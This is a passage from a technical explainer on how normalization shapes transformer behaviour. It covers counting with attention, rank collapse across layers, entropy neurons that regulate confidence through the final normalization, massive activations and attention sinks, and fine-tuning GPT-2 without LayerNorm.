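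The limit in the last row matters little for real transformers. It arises because normalized embeddings have fixed length, which caps the attention scores and therefore γ. At d = 16 the proof places the limit between 27 and 110 characters, but at d = 4,096, e^√d is about 6 × 10²⁷. Learned query and key matrices remove the limit at any dimension.

Reading out the count with a classifier also avoids the growing weights. The classifier has one output vector for each possible count and chooses the count whose vector scores highest, much as a language model chooses a token. Bounded weights are enough under every placement because neighbouring counts only have to stay in order, not be evenly spaced. However, storing a vector for every count takes space proportional to L, and the margin between the highest score and the next shrinks. After a LayerNorm, the construction's smallest margin falls like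 1/L⁴, as the hash's does, because both compare the same closely spaced directions.

### Trained counters

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* trains such models from random weights with d = 16. With LayerNorm after attention and no gain, the rounding model packed the counts from 0 to 1,000 into an arc of 0.0002 radians, where its output is nearly linear, while the classifier spread them over 1.7 radians. The classifier's smallest winning margin fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Its training didn't succeed without a learned score multiplier, which reached several hundred thousand. At L = 1,000, only one of three classifiers got every input right.

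Another experiment capped the length of every trained vector and measured the longest sentences that a rounding model could learn to count without error.

| Cap on each vector's length | No normalization | LayerNorm after attention, no gain | LayerNorm after attention, learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 500 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

The first two columns grow at close to the predicted rates. The values in the third are at least ten times as large as those in the other two, but they grow more slowly than predicted, and at the largest cap they fall below the 20,000 that the hand-built solution guarantees. This shortfall was probably due to the optimizer rather than the architecture. No column has a gain without a normalization, so the experiment cannot show which of the two produced the third column's advantage.

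The same paper looks for crowding in Qwen3-4B, a trained language model that uses RMSNorm. The task was to count one kind of item in 256-item lists. The model's final residual stream vectors for neighbouring counts were less than half as far apart between 91 and 100 as between 1 and 10. This resembles the crowding in the small models, but the paper says it is not a test of the same mechanism. The vectors come from before the final RMSNorm, and a large model has many other ways to represent a count.

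### Counting past the training length

According to the summary in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud found in 2023 that LayerNorm and softmax averaging hinder generalization to larger counts, and that a small encoder without either counted correctly on inputs larger than those in its training data.

The two sets of results are consistent if we distinguish counting up to a known limit from counting beyond it. The table shows the formulas above applied to three models, each with fixed weights. The second and third models are barely accurate enough at a count of 100.

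| True count | Linear attention, no normalization | Softmax, no normalization (γ = 20,000) | LayerNorm after attention (ω = 1/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 952 | 707 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,667 | 995 |

The normalized model cannot predict more than 1,000 because its angle cannot exceed a quarter turn. It reaches its limit sooner for the same reason that it needed less magnification to reach 100. A smaller ω would extend its range, but the training data, which only goes up to 100, doesn't require one. Linear attention has no such limit, which is consistent with the success of the encoder that used neither softmax nor LayerNorm.

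*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* offers a related hypothesis for larger models. Training may increase the size of the weights only as much as the training inputs require. If so, no model with weights of that size can count much longer inputs, whatever data it was trained on. The paper doesn't test this on its own trained counters, which it evaluates only up to the length each was trained for.

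## Keeping token vectors distinct through many attention layers

Attention can count by averaging, but averaging also makes the tokens that receive the averages more alike. If every layer only averaged, all tokens would end up with almost the same vector, and later layers could hardly distinguish one position from another. Researchers disagree about whether normalization affects this convergence.

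### Two tokens under repeated averaging

Suppose two tokens have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in every layer each token gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other a weight of 0.25.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 53° |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 28° |
| 3 | (0.563, 0.438) | (0.438, 0.563) | 14° |
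| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) | 0.1° |

If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix, its rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which is one when all the rows are parallel. In rank collapse, the matrix approaches a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows. The name is slightly misleading, because the matrix in this example has rank two after any finite number of layers and only its limit has rank one.

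*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that without residual connections or feed-forward layers, attention can make token vectors collapse together much faster than this. Real attention weights depend on the tokens, so if the tokens differ by a small amount R, their attention weights differ by order R², and the averages they receive differ by only order R³. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. The theorem requires small enough weights and initial differences, but the collapse seems more general. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens in all three rapidly became alike.

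### The argument that normalization plays no role

Dong and colleagues also claim that layer normalization "plays no role" in rank collapse, but *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) points out a mistake in their argument. Dong and colleagues write normalization as multiplying the token matrix from the right, which the value matrix can absorb. Multiplying from the right scales the columns, which are coordinates, whereas normalization scales the rows, which are tokens.

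A simpler argument for the same claim is that radial scaling multiplies each token's vector by a positive number, which never changes the rank of the matrix. In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) extends this to LayerNorm with nonzero gains and no bias, provided that no linear combination of the tokens equals the all-ones vector. He concludes that LayerNorm neither contributes to rank collapse nor mitigates it.

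He also states, incorrectly, that LayerNorm preserves the dimension of the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains all the tokens. The tokens (0, 2, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (2, 0, −2) lie on a straight line and meet his conditions, but LayerNorm moves them to three different points on a circle, so no line contains them all.

The result about matrix rank is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In the table above, attention leaves the rank at exactly two in every layer, so the same reasoning would imply that attention plays no role in rank collapse either. To find normalization's long-run effect, one has to follow the directions of the tokens through many layers.

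### When rescaling fails to help

Wu and colleagues do this for a stack of single attention heads, each followed by a normalization, with no residual connections or feed-forward layers. Their LayerNorm scales each token vector to length 1, without centring, gain or bias, which they note is RMSNorm. They assume that every token can attend to itself and that the query and key matrices stay bounded, so no permitted attention weight falls below some fixed positive number.

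Without normalization, token vectors converge exponentially to a common vector if products of the value matrices stay bounded and the mask lets all tokens attend to one shared token, directly or through intermediate tokens. In a causal mask, which lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier positions, the first token is the shared one. The proven bound on the convergence rate is weaker when the shared token's influence takes more layers to reach the others, so restricting attention to nearby tokens may slow the convergence.

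Normalization doesn't prevent collapse if the value matrices are orthogonal and no two tokens start more than 90° apart. An orthogonal value matrix rotates or reflects all the tokens together, so it cannot move any two of them further apart.

### Two tokens that rescaling keeps apart

The counterexample uses two tokens in two dimensions and a value matrix that treats directions differently. A causal mask restricts the first token to attending to itself. All attention scores are zero, so the second token gives equal weight to both. The value matrix maps (a, b) to (a, b + wa) for some fixed w greater than 1.

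Set w = 2 and start the first token at (0, 1), where it stays. The second starts at (−1, 0).

| Layers | Second token, with rescaling | Angle to first | Second token, without rescaling | Angle to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 90° | (−1, 0) | 90° |
| 1 | (−0.707, −0.707) | 135° | (−0.5, −0.5) | 135° |
| 2 | (−0.533, −0.846) | 148° | (−0.25, −0.25) | 135° |
| 3 | (−0.505, −0.863) | 150° | (−0.125, 0.125) | 45° |
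| 5 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 150° | (−0.031, 0.656) | 3° |
| 10 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 150° | (−0.001, 0.979) | 0.06° |

The rank stays at two in both versions. After one layer, the vectors have the same directions in both, because rescaling a vector doesn't turn it. The versions differ in the next average, where a vector's length determines how much it contributes.

We can see this most clearly at the resting point (−0.5, −0.866):

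1. Averaging with (0, 1) gives (−0.25, 0.067), which has turned towards the first token.
2. The value matrix adds twice the first coordinate to the second and gives (−0.25, −0.433). This reverses the turn exactly, but the vector is now only half as long.
3. Rescaling doubles it, so the next layer starts from the same point and the cancellation repeats.

Without the rescaling, the next layer averages (0, 1) with a vector of length 0.5. The first token contributes as much to the average as before, but the correction from the value matrix is half as large. The second token's vector turns to within 75° of the first and then keeps turning towards it.

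Over ten layers of plain averaging, the weight of the second token's original vector falls to 1/1,024, while the first token's weight approaches one. If normalization doubles the second token at each layer, its weight stays at one and the first token's weight grows only to ten. Applying the value matrix ten times cancels those ten copies of the first token. Normalization changes the outcome because it doubles only the second token, whereas scaling both tokens by the same factor would not have changed their directions.

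The example needs no centring, though LayerNorm could also produce it with three coordinates instead of two.

Whether the tokens avoid collapse also depends on where they start. With the first token at (0, 1), the second reaches the resting point if it starts within a certain 150° arc of the circle, about 42 percent of the possible directions. From almost everywhere else, it converges to the first token.

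### Resting states of every rank

Wu and colleagues generalize the example to N tokens in d dimensions. Their value matrix has ones on the diagonal and w directly above it. For every k from 1 to the smaller of N and d, the system has at least 2ᵏ resting states of rank k. They also prove that a set of inputs with positive probability never converges to rank one, but the proof assumes each token's predecessors have already settled. In their simulations, the full variety of resting states attracts relatively few inputs. The construction relies on the causal mask's one-way influence, and they leave open whether bidirectional attention allows anything similar.

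A full-rank state can still be close to rank one. The construction takes w to be at least N so that resting states of every rank can coexist. With 100 tokens, more than 99.99 percent of the total squared length in the full-rank state then lies along a single direction. The tokens are linearly independent, but they point almost exactly along one line, some in one direction and some in the other.

A similar caution applies to their experiment with BERT. In a randomly initialized BERT reduced to attention alone, the distance of the tokens from their mean fell exponentially to zero. Adding LayerNorm kept it well above zero, even through 128 layers. But this is an absolute distance, so it also falls when all the vectors get shorter. With LayerNorm, a BERT vector has a length of about 28 at the start of training. If 128 such vectors had a combined distance of 10 from their mean (the root of the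 summed squares), the mean would account for 99.9 percent of their squared length. The experiment therefore shows that the tokens stayed different, but it doesn't by itself show that they pointed in usefully different directions.

### Attention as motion on a sphere

Theorists often treat depth as time and each token as a moving particle. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) notes that, without normalization, the particles typically diverge to infinity or shrink to the origin. Normalization keeps them on a sphere, or at least ensures that only their directions affect the output, since a transformer normalizes the residual stream once more at the end.

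Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, use this picture to compare placements. They write a token as rθ, where r is its length and θ a unit vector. In their model, which includes residual connections, the direction moves according to

dθ/dt = (1/s) × (the part of the attention output perpendicular to θ).

The placement of normalization affects the tokens through s, which slows their movement. It also affects their paths, because tokens of different lengths move at different speeds. The table gives s and two of its effects when the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The starting speed is the initial increase in cosine similarity per unit of time for 1,000 perpendicular tokens of length 1. The last column shows how the remaining gap, one minus the cosine similarity, shrinks once the tokens are close.

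| Placement | s | Starting speed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 1 | 0.002 | proportional to e^(−2t) |
| Pre-norm | r | 0.002 | proportional to 1/t² |
| Peri-norm | r × length of the attention output | 0.063 | proportional to 1/t² |

Once the token vectors point in nearly the same direction, each pre-norm layer adds nearly the same vector to the stream. The stream's length therefore grows in proportion to depth, and each new update changes its direction less. Between layers 10 and 20, the gap between token directions would shrink by a factor of four with pre-norm and by a factor of nearly 500 million with post-norm. Tokens converge faster at first with peri-norm than with pre-norm because the average of many perpendicular vectors is short, and peri-norm's second normalization lengthens it.

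Karagodin and colleagues recommend peri-norm for making good use of both early and late layers. That is a lot to conclude from a model in which tokens only cluster. From random starting points, post-norm tokens converge to a single point with probability one. Pre-norm and peri-norm tokens do too if the scores are sharp enough for the number of tokens. Placement affects only how fast the tokens become alike. This agrees with the result for orthogonal value matrices, since the model's value matrix is the identity, which is orthogonal. Fixing it to the identity also excludes the kind of value matrix that kept the two tokens apart.

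The difference between placements also depends on how quickly the stream lengthens. In randomly initialized transformers, its length grows roughly like √t instead of t. If nothing else in the model changed, the gap between layers 10 and 20 would then shrink by a factor of about 190 instead of four. The length may grow differently in trained networks. Kan and colleagues prove that it grows at most linearly with depth under peri-norm, while their bound for pre-norm with weight decay allows exponential growth. A longer stream slows the tokens only if its length grows faster than the updates.

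The particles on the sphere converge to one point even though they have residual connections. They can have full rank at every moment along the way, so high rank does little to keep token vectors distinct. Cirrincione proves that adding the attention output to the stream raises the rank for almost every input whose rank is not already as high as possible. He takes this to mean that residual connections generically obstruct collapse, but higher rank does not rule out this kind of convergence.

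### Adding feed-forward layers

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, test a model much closer to those in use, a 48-layer decoder in the style of Llama 2 with RMSNorm, feed-forward layers and about 180 million parameters. They measure token similarity as the share of the tokens' total squared length that remains after replacing each token with the mean of all tokens. This share is 1 if all tokens are identical and 1/n if n tokens of equal length are mutually perpendicular.

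They approximate attention at initialization by a plain average over each token and its predecessors. For long sequences and similarities well above 1/n, their formula for the increase in similarity τ from one attention layer is roughly

sτ(1 − τ)/(1 + sτ).

Here s measures the size of the attention update relative to the stream. With post-norm and their standard initialization, s is 1/9 at every layer, so an attention layer would raise a similarity of 0.5 by about 0.026. With pre-norm, the stream lengthens while the updates keep their size, so s falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth and similarity grows more slowly. RMSNorm thus affects similarity mainly by setting how large the next update is relative to the stream.

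The measurements had the predicted sign and overall size but visibly differed from the prediction. Similarity between token vectors rose and levelled off faster with post-norm than with pre-norm. Subtracting the plain average from the attention weights removed most of the rise. The feed-forward layers reduced similarity slightly, by at most about 0.011 per layer according to the theory.

These figures describe random weights. A trained feed-forward layer can enlarge the difference between two similar tokens much more, though it cannot separate identical ones because it applies the same function to every token. The results for pure attention therefore show that attention tends to make token vectors similar, but they don't predict how similar the vectors become in a trained transformer. Wu and colleagues found that trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models all kept their token vectors at full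 rank, although the vectors gradually concentrated in a narrow region. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium and in trained vision transformers, where groups of tokens have a cosine similarity of 1.

Training can also fail to undo the similarity present at initialization. Wang and colleagues trained their post-norm model stably for 40,000 steps at a maximum learning rate of 0.0006. At 0.0008, the training loss and the similarity in the last layer both jumped at about step 2,644. In collapsed runs, the loss stayed near that of a model that ignores the context and predicts each token by its overall frequency.

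Wang and colleagues explain the failure to recover by how gradients pass backwards through RMSNorm, which divides the gradient by the root mean square of its input vector. In a post-norm model, the residual path runs through every normalization, so when the vectors before normalization grow long, the gradient can shrink repeatedly on its way to the early layers. In the collapsing run, gradients in those layers fell by orders of magnitude within a few steps. In a pre-norm model, the residual path bypasses the normalization, so the gradient along that path reaches the early layers without shrinking. Wang and colleagues say they don't know what triggers the jump.

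## Controlling a language model's confidence through the final normalization

A language model normalizes its residual stream one last time before it predicts the next token, and some trained models use this step to adjust how confident their predictions are. A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer lengthen the vector in directions that hardly affect the predictions, and normalization then shrinks the rest of the vector. The evidence comes from interventions on trained models, so it concerns what models do as well as what they can represent.

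### From the last vector to probabilities

Let x be the residual stream vector after the last layer, already centred if the model uses LayerNorm. The final normalization gives x length √d, and the score, or logit, of each token t is the dot product of the result with that token's row uₜ in the unembedding matrix:

zₜ = uₜ · √d x/‖x‖.

The gain is folded into the rows here, and a LayerNorm bias would add a fixed number to each logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so if only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by D, the token with the larger logit gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)).

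Suppose that x has length 3 and that, after normalization, the leading token has a logit lead of 5. A neuron then adds a perpendicular component of length 4 that has no direct effect on the logit difference. The vector's length rises to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the original component is three fifths as large after normalization as it was before the addition, and the logit difference falls from 5 to 3.

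| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Length before normalization | 3 | 5 |
| Difference between the logits | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of the leading token | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the other token | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Entropy | 0.06 bits | 0.28 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. The neuron makes the model less confident without changing which token is most likely. In general, adding a component of length n to a relevant component of length r divides every logit difference by √(1 + n²/r²), as raising the softmax temperature would.

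This hedges against a wrong prediction. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. In the example, the neuron raises the loss by 0.04 when the leading token is right and lowers it by 1.96 when the other token is. It therefore lowers the average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time.

### Why centring can't do this

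Centring is a linear projection P, so P(x + n) = Px + Pn. With centring alone, adding n leaves the logits unchanged if the unembedding maps Pn to zero. Radial scaling divides all components by one shared length, so adding a component that the unembedding maps to zero can still shrink the components that affect the logits. RMSNorm, which scales without centring, is enough for this. A LayerNorm model can't use the all-ones direction this way, because centring removes anything written along it before the model computes the length.

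Without normalization, a single neuron could hardly control the model's confidence in this way. It always writes along the same direction, but to bring the leading tokens' logits closer together it would have to write against whichever tokens lead, and those change with the context.

A model can also lower its confidence without changing the scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Unlike a rescaling, this favours some tokens over others, moving the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies.

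### A large neuron with almost no direct effect

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the first neuron they could connect to this mechanism. They looked for neurons with large weights, reasoning that weight decay would have shrunk the weights if they weren't useful. In their version of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights also had the smallest variance in its effects on the logits. It was in the last layer, so it could affect only the prediction, yet it seemed to barely change it.

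When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, the divisor in the final LayerNorm and the entropy both rose sharply, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, which wrote in nearly the opposite direction, had the opposite effects. They call this perhaps the second documented mechanism involving LayerNorm, after Brody and colleagues' work on attention.

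They also caution that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model normally uses the neuron this way, and they noticed cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy. In some of these cases, the stream may already have had a negative component along the neuron's direction. For example, if a stream vector of length 5 has a component of −4 along that direction, adding 4 shortens the vector to 3 and makes the model more confident.

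Stolfo and colleagues then found where these "entropy neurons" write. They used the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into this near-null space.

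Surprisingly, training leaves some directions nearly unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes, since it encourages a model to store information redundantly. In two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the smallest singular values were markedly lower in the version trained with it.

### Holding the scale fixed

To test whether the neurons really act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways:

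- For the total effect, the final normalization computes its divisor from the changed vector, as usual.
- For the direct effect, it keeps the divisor from the original vector.

In the worked example, removing the neuron raises the logit difference from 3 to 5 if the divisor is recomputed. If the divisor stays at its old value, the difference remains 3, so the direct effect is zero. For a neuron that only promotes certain tokens, the effects with and without recomputing the divisor should be nearly equal.

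They ran this on 25,600 tokens of web text in GPT-2 Small, with six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

They summarize normalization's share of the effect as 1 − direct effect/total effect. The two routes can work against each other, so this isn't a true share. If the direct route raises the loss by 0.02 and rescaling lowers it by 0.01, the formula gives −1. But a value near 0.8 means that most of a neuron's effect disappears when the scale is held fixed.

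| Model | Final normalization | Approximate share through normalization, entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

Both the strong and the weak results include an RMSNorm model, as one would expect if centring plays no part. Stolfo and colleagues don't know why the models differ so much, but suggest architecture and training settings as possible reasons. In Pythia and Gemma, most of these neurons' effect evidently doesn't go through the normalization.

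### Hedging on repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small behaves like the hedge in the example. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents large losses when a confident prediction is wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron was active at that point. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern for the strongest such neuron in Llama 2 7B.

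Repeated text gives a cleaner test, because a model can become very confident that a passage will continue as it did the first time. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of text to make a 200-token input. During the second copy, they capped the GPT-2 Small neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

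They also found that induction heads help activate the neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of them to attend only to the first token of the input, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. Results on naturally occurring repeated phrases were consistent with those on the artificial inputs. *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that this leaves open what happens when a model has to reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training.

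*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy disproportionately more than the loss. It also reports that these neurons no longer control the model's confidence once LayerNorm is removed.

### The directions are not completely silent

The mechanism works perfectly only if the unembedding maps the neuron's output to zero. Xu (2026) shows in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that small effects on the logits can still matter. If "cup" and "glass" are the two likely continuations, a tiny change in the difference between their logits can reverse the prediction, while large changes to the logits of thousands of implausible tokens have no effect.

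Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, holding the final normalization's scale fixed. Changes along the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length. Yet on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because the most likely tokens often differ along these directions. The effect on the probabilities varied widely across documents and exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model.

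This weakens one of the standard ways to identify entropy neurons. The variance that Gurnee and colleagues used counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so a neuron can have a very low variance and still determine which of the two leading tokens is more likely. The fixed-scale intervention doesn't have this problem, because it measures the loss. Xu's result also doesn't refute the findings for GPT-2 Small or Llama 2 7B, because neither is among the ten models and Stolfo and colleagues define the null space more narrowly, as about 1 percent of the directions in Llama 2 7B. The two studies agree best on Pythia, where both found a large direct effect.

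### Entropy neurons in other models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, selecting neurons that write into the near-null space and have little effect on the variance of the logits. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons have smaller output weights than the others, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the mechanism, because adding a short component barely changes the total length. With r = 3, a perpendicular component of length 0.3 would lower the logit differences by only half a percent. Such neurons would need very large activations, or an existing component along the same direction, to affect confidence much.

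They then gave each model a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy the false answer, give the one it had learned, or give some other answer. In Phi-1.5, setting 12 entropy neurons to their average activations turned 2.5 percent of these other answers into copies, compared with 0.3 percent for random sets of neurons. It had very little effect on conflicts between context and learned knowledge, turning only 0.4 percent of the learned answers into copies, compared with 0.2 percent for random sets.

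Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but the rescaling mechanism can't explain all of these switches. The models always output the token with the highest logit, and dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is highest. A LayerNorm bias complicates this slightly because the fixed logits it adds don't shrink with the rest. But Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm and has no such bias, has the highest switching rate they cite, 6.2 percent. The selected neurons must therefore have changed the ranking directly, which agrees with Xu's finding about the leading candidates.

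*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both and had similar weights, and the paper concludes that they can't explain the differences in confidence between the models. That conclusion seems too strong, because it is based on comparing weights, and the same neuron could still be active more often or more strongly after further training.

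### Very large activations that become constants

Trained models also use radial scaling earlier in the network, where it affects attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of a few tokens reach very large values. In Llama 2 13B, two coordinates of the first token average about −1,278 and −788 across different texts, while a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.4. The standard deviations of the two large values are about 1 percent of those averages.

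RMSNorm turns such a token into nearly the same vector every time. For example, it scales the four-coordinate vectors (300, 400, 2, −1) and (600, 800, −3, 5) to length 2, giving (1.2, 1.6, 0.008, −0.004) and (1.2, 1.6, −0.006, 0.010). The second vector was twice as long as the first, and their last two coordinates had opposite signs, but the results are nearly identical. This requires the large coordinates to keep a fixed ratio, as they do in trained models.

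Centring barely affects the result. The two large values would shift the mean across Llama 2 13B's 5,120 dimensions by only 0.4. GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, has massive activations too.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how attention uses these vectors in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward layer produces the large values, and the residual connection carries them through most of the network until a late layer cancels them. Between those two layers, each attention layer receives an almost constant vector for that token, so each head computes an almost constant key. Many heads learn queries that give this key a high score whatever the text is about. The token becomes an "attention sink", which receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the phenomenon to RMSNorm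 and the feed-forward weights of one layer.

A head can attend to a sink with little effect on the stream. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output for the first token is about 19 times shorter than its average output for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token adds almost nothing. A sink can also supply a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive-activation tokens contributed nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

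Their interventions show that trained models depend on these values. Setting the two large coordinates in Llama 2 13B to zero at the layer where they first appear raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88, so the model needs the constants but not the small variations around them.

### Attention sinks without massive activations

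A model can depend on something that another model performs equally well without. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing only the normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peri-norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
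| Peri-norm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Peri-norm limits how much any layer can add to the residual stream, which makes very large values harder to build up. Sinks were almost as common with peri-norm as before, and more common with DynamicTanh. Sinks can therefore form without RMSNorm, although ordinary pre-norm models use it to form them.

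Another experiment shows the effect of radial scaling directly. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. Once a few coordinates dominate a vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized result, so the larger activations were no reason to expect more sinks.

Giving each attention head a gate that depends on the current input removed most of the need for attention sinks and very large activations. With a separate gate for each channel, the sink ratio fell to 4.5 percent, the largest activation fell to 202, and perplexity was 10.0. This supports the idea that sinks serve to reduce a head's output.

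*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a different explanation for why training produces massive activations. When many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all flow back through it. As in the collapsing post-norm model, RMSNorm passes back smaller gradients when its input vector is longer, so massive activations could protect the earlier layers from very large gradients. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradients that flow through the values in a test suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This explanation and the one based on constant keys can both be true, because massive activations that arise to dampen gradients during training can still supply a constant key in the finished model.

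## Removing normalization from trained models and replacing it in new ones

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small and found that the model recovered almost completely with some further training. If language models needed the computations that normalization makes possible, the damage should have lasted. He had reasoned in an Alignment Forum post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, that removal should be feasible if LayerNorm does no important computation. Other researchers train new models with a different function in place of normalization.

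### Replacing the divisor with a constant

Heimersheim removed LayerNorm's nonlinear step by replacing σ with a constant σ̄, its average over a few texts:

x ↦ g ⊙ (x − μ𝟏)/σ̄ + b.

The operation still centres its input and applies a gain and bias, but it is now a linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. This leaves softmax and GELU as the model's only nonlinearities.

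Making this change everywhere at once broke the model irreparably. Its loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Heimersheim therefore made the change gradually:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 for about 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Fix the divisor of the LayerNorm before the first feed-forward layer, fine-tune for a few steps, then do the same in the next layer, and so on.
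3. Repeat this for the LayerNorms before attention, first where they feed the queries and keys, then where they feed the values, which proved more sensitive. Then fix the final LayerNorm.
4. Until this point, give the first token and the end-of-text markers a constant of their own, because their vectors are much longer. Now remove these exceptions too.

A typical run used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. As a control, Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 for just as long with LayerNorm intact. On OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset, the best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for the control. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that an increase of 0.05, the gap on The Pile, is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

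### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They added a penalty that encourages all tokens to have similar standard deviations just before the final normalization. The table gives the loss of the fine-tuned control, then the loss of the model without LayerNorm. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

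| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 157 million | 3.013 → 3.080 | 2.851 → 2.885 | 2.811 → 2.876 |
| Medium | 259 million | 2.739 → 2.764 | 2.575 → 2.658 | 2.572 → 2.635 |
| Large | 310 million | 2.624 → 2.638 | 2.623 → 2.750 | 2.507 → 2.516 |
| XL | 413 million | 2.480 → 2.505 | 2.467 → 130.2 | 2.382 → 2.399 |

On OpenWebText and the filtered data, removing LayerNorm reduces performance less in the two larger models than in GPT-2 Small. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap between models with and without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

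Baroni and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, and suggest that normalization could be removed from still larger models. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens. This may be largely because the schedule removes normalizations a few steps apart. GPT-2 Small has 37 to remove and GPT-2 XL has 145, if we count the two uses before attention separately.

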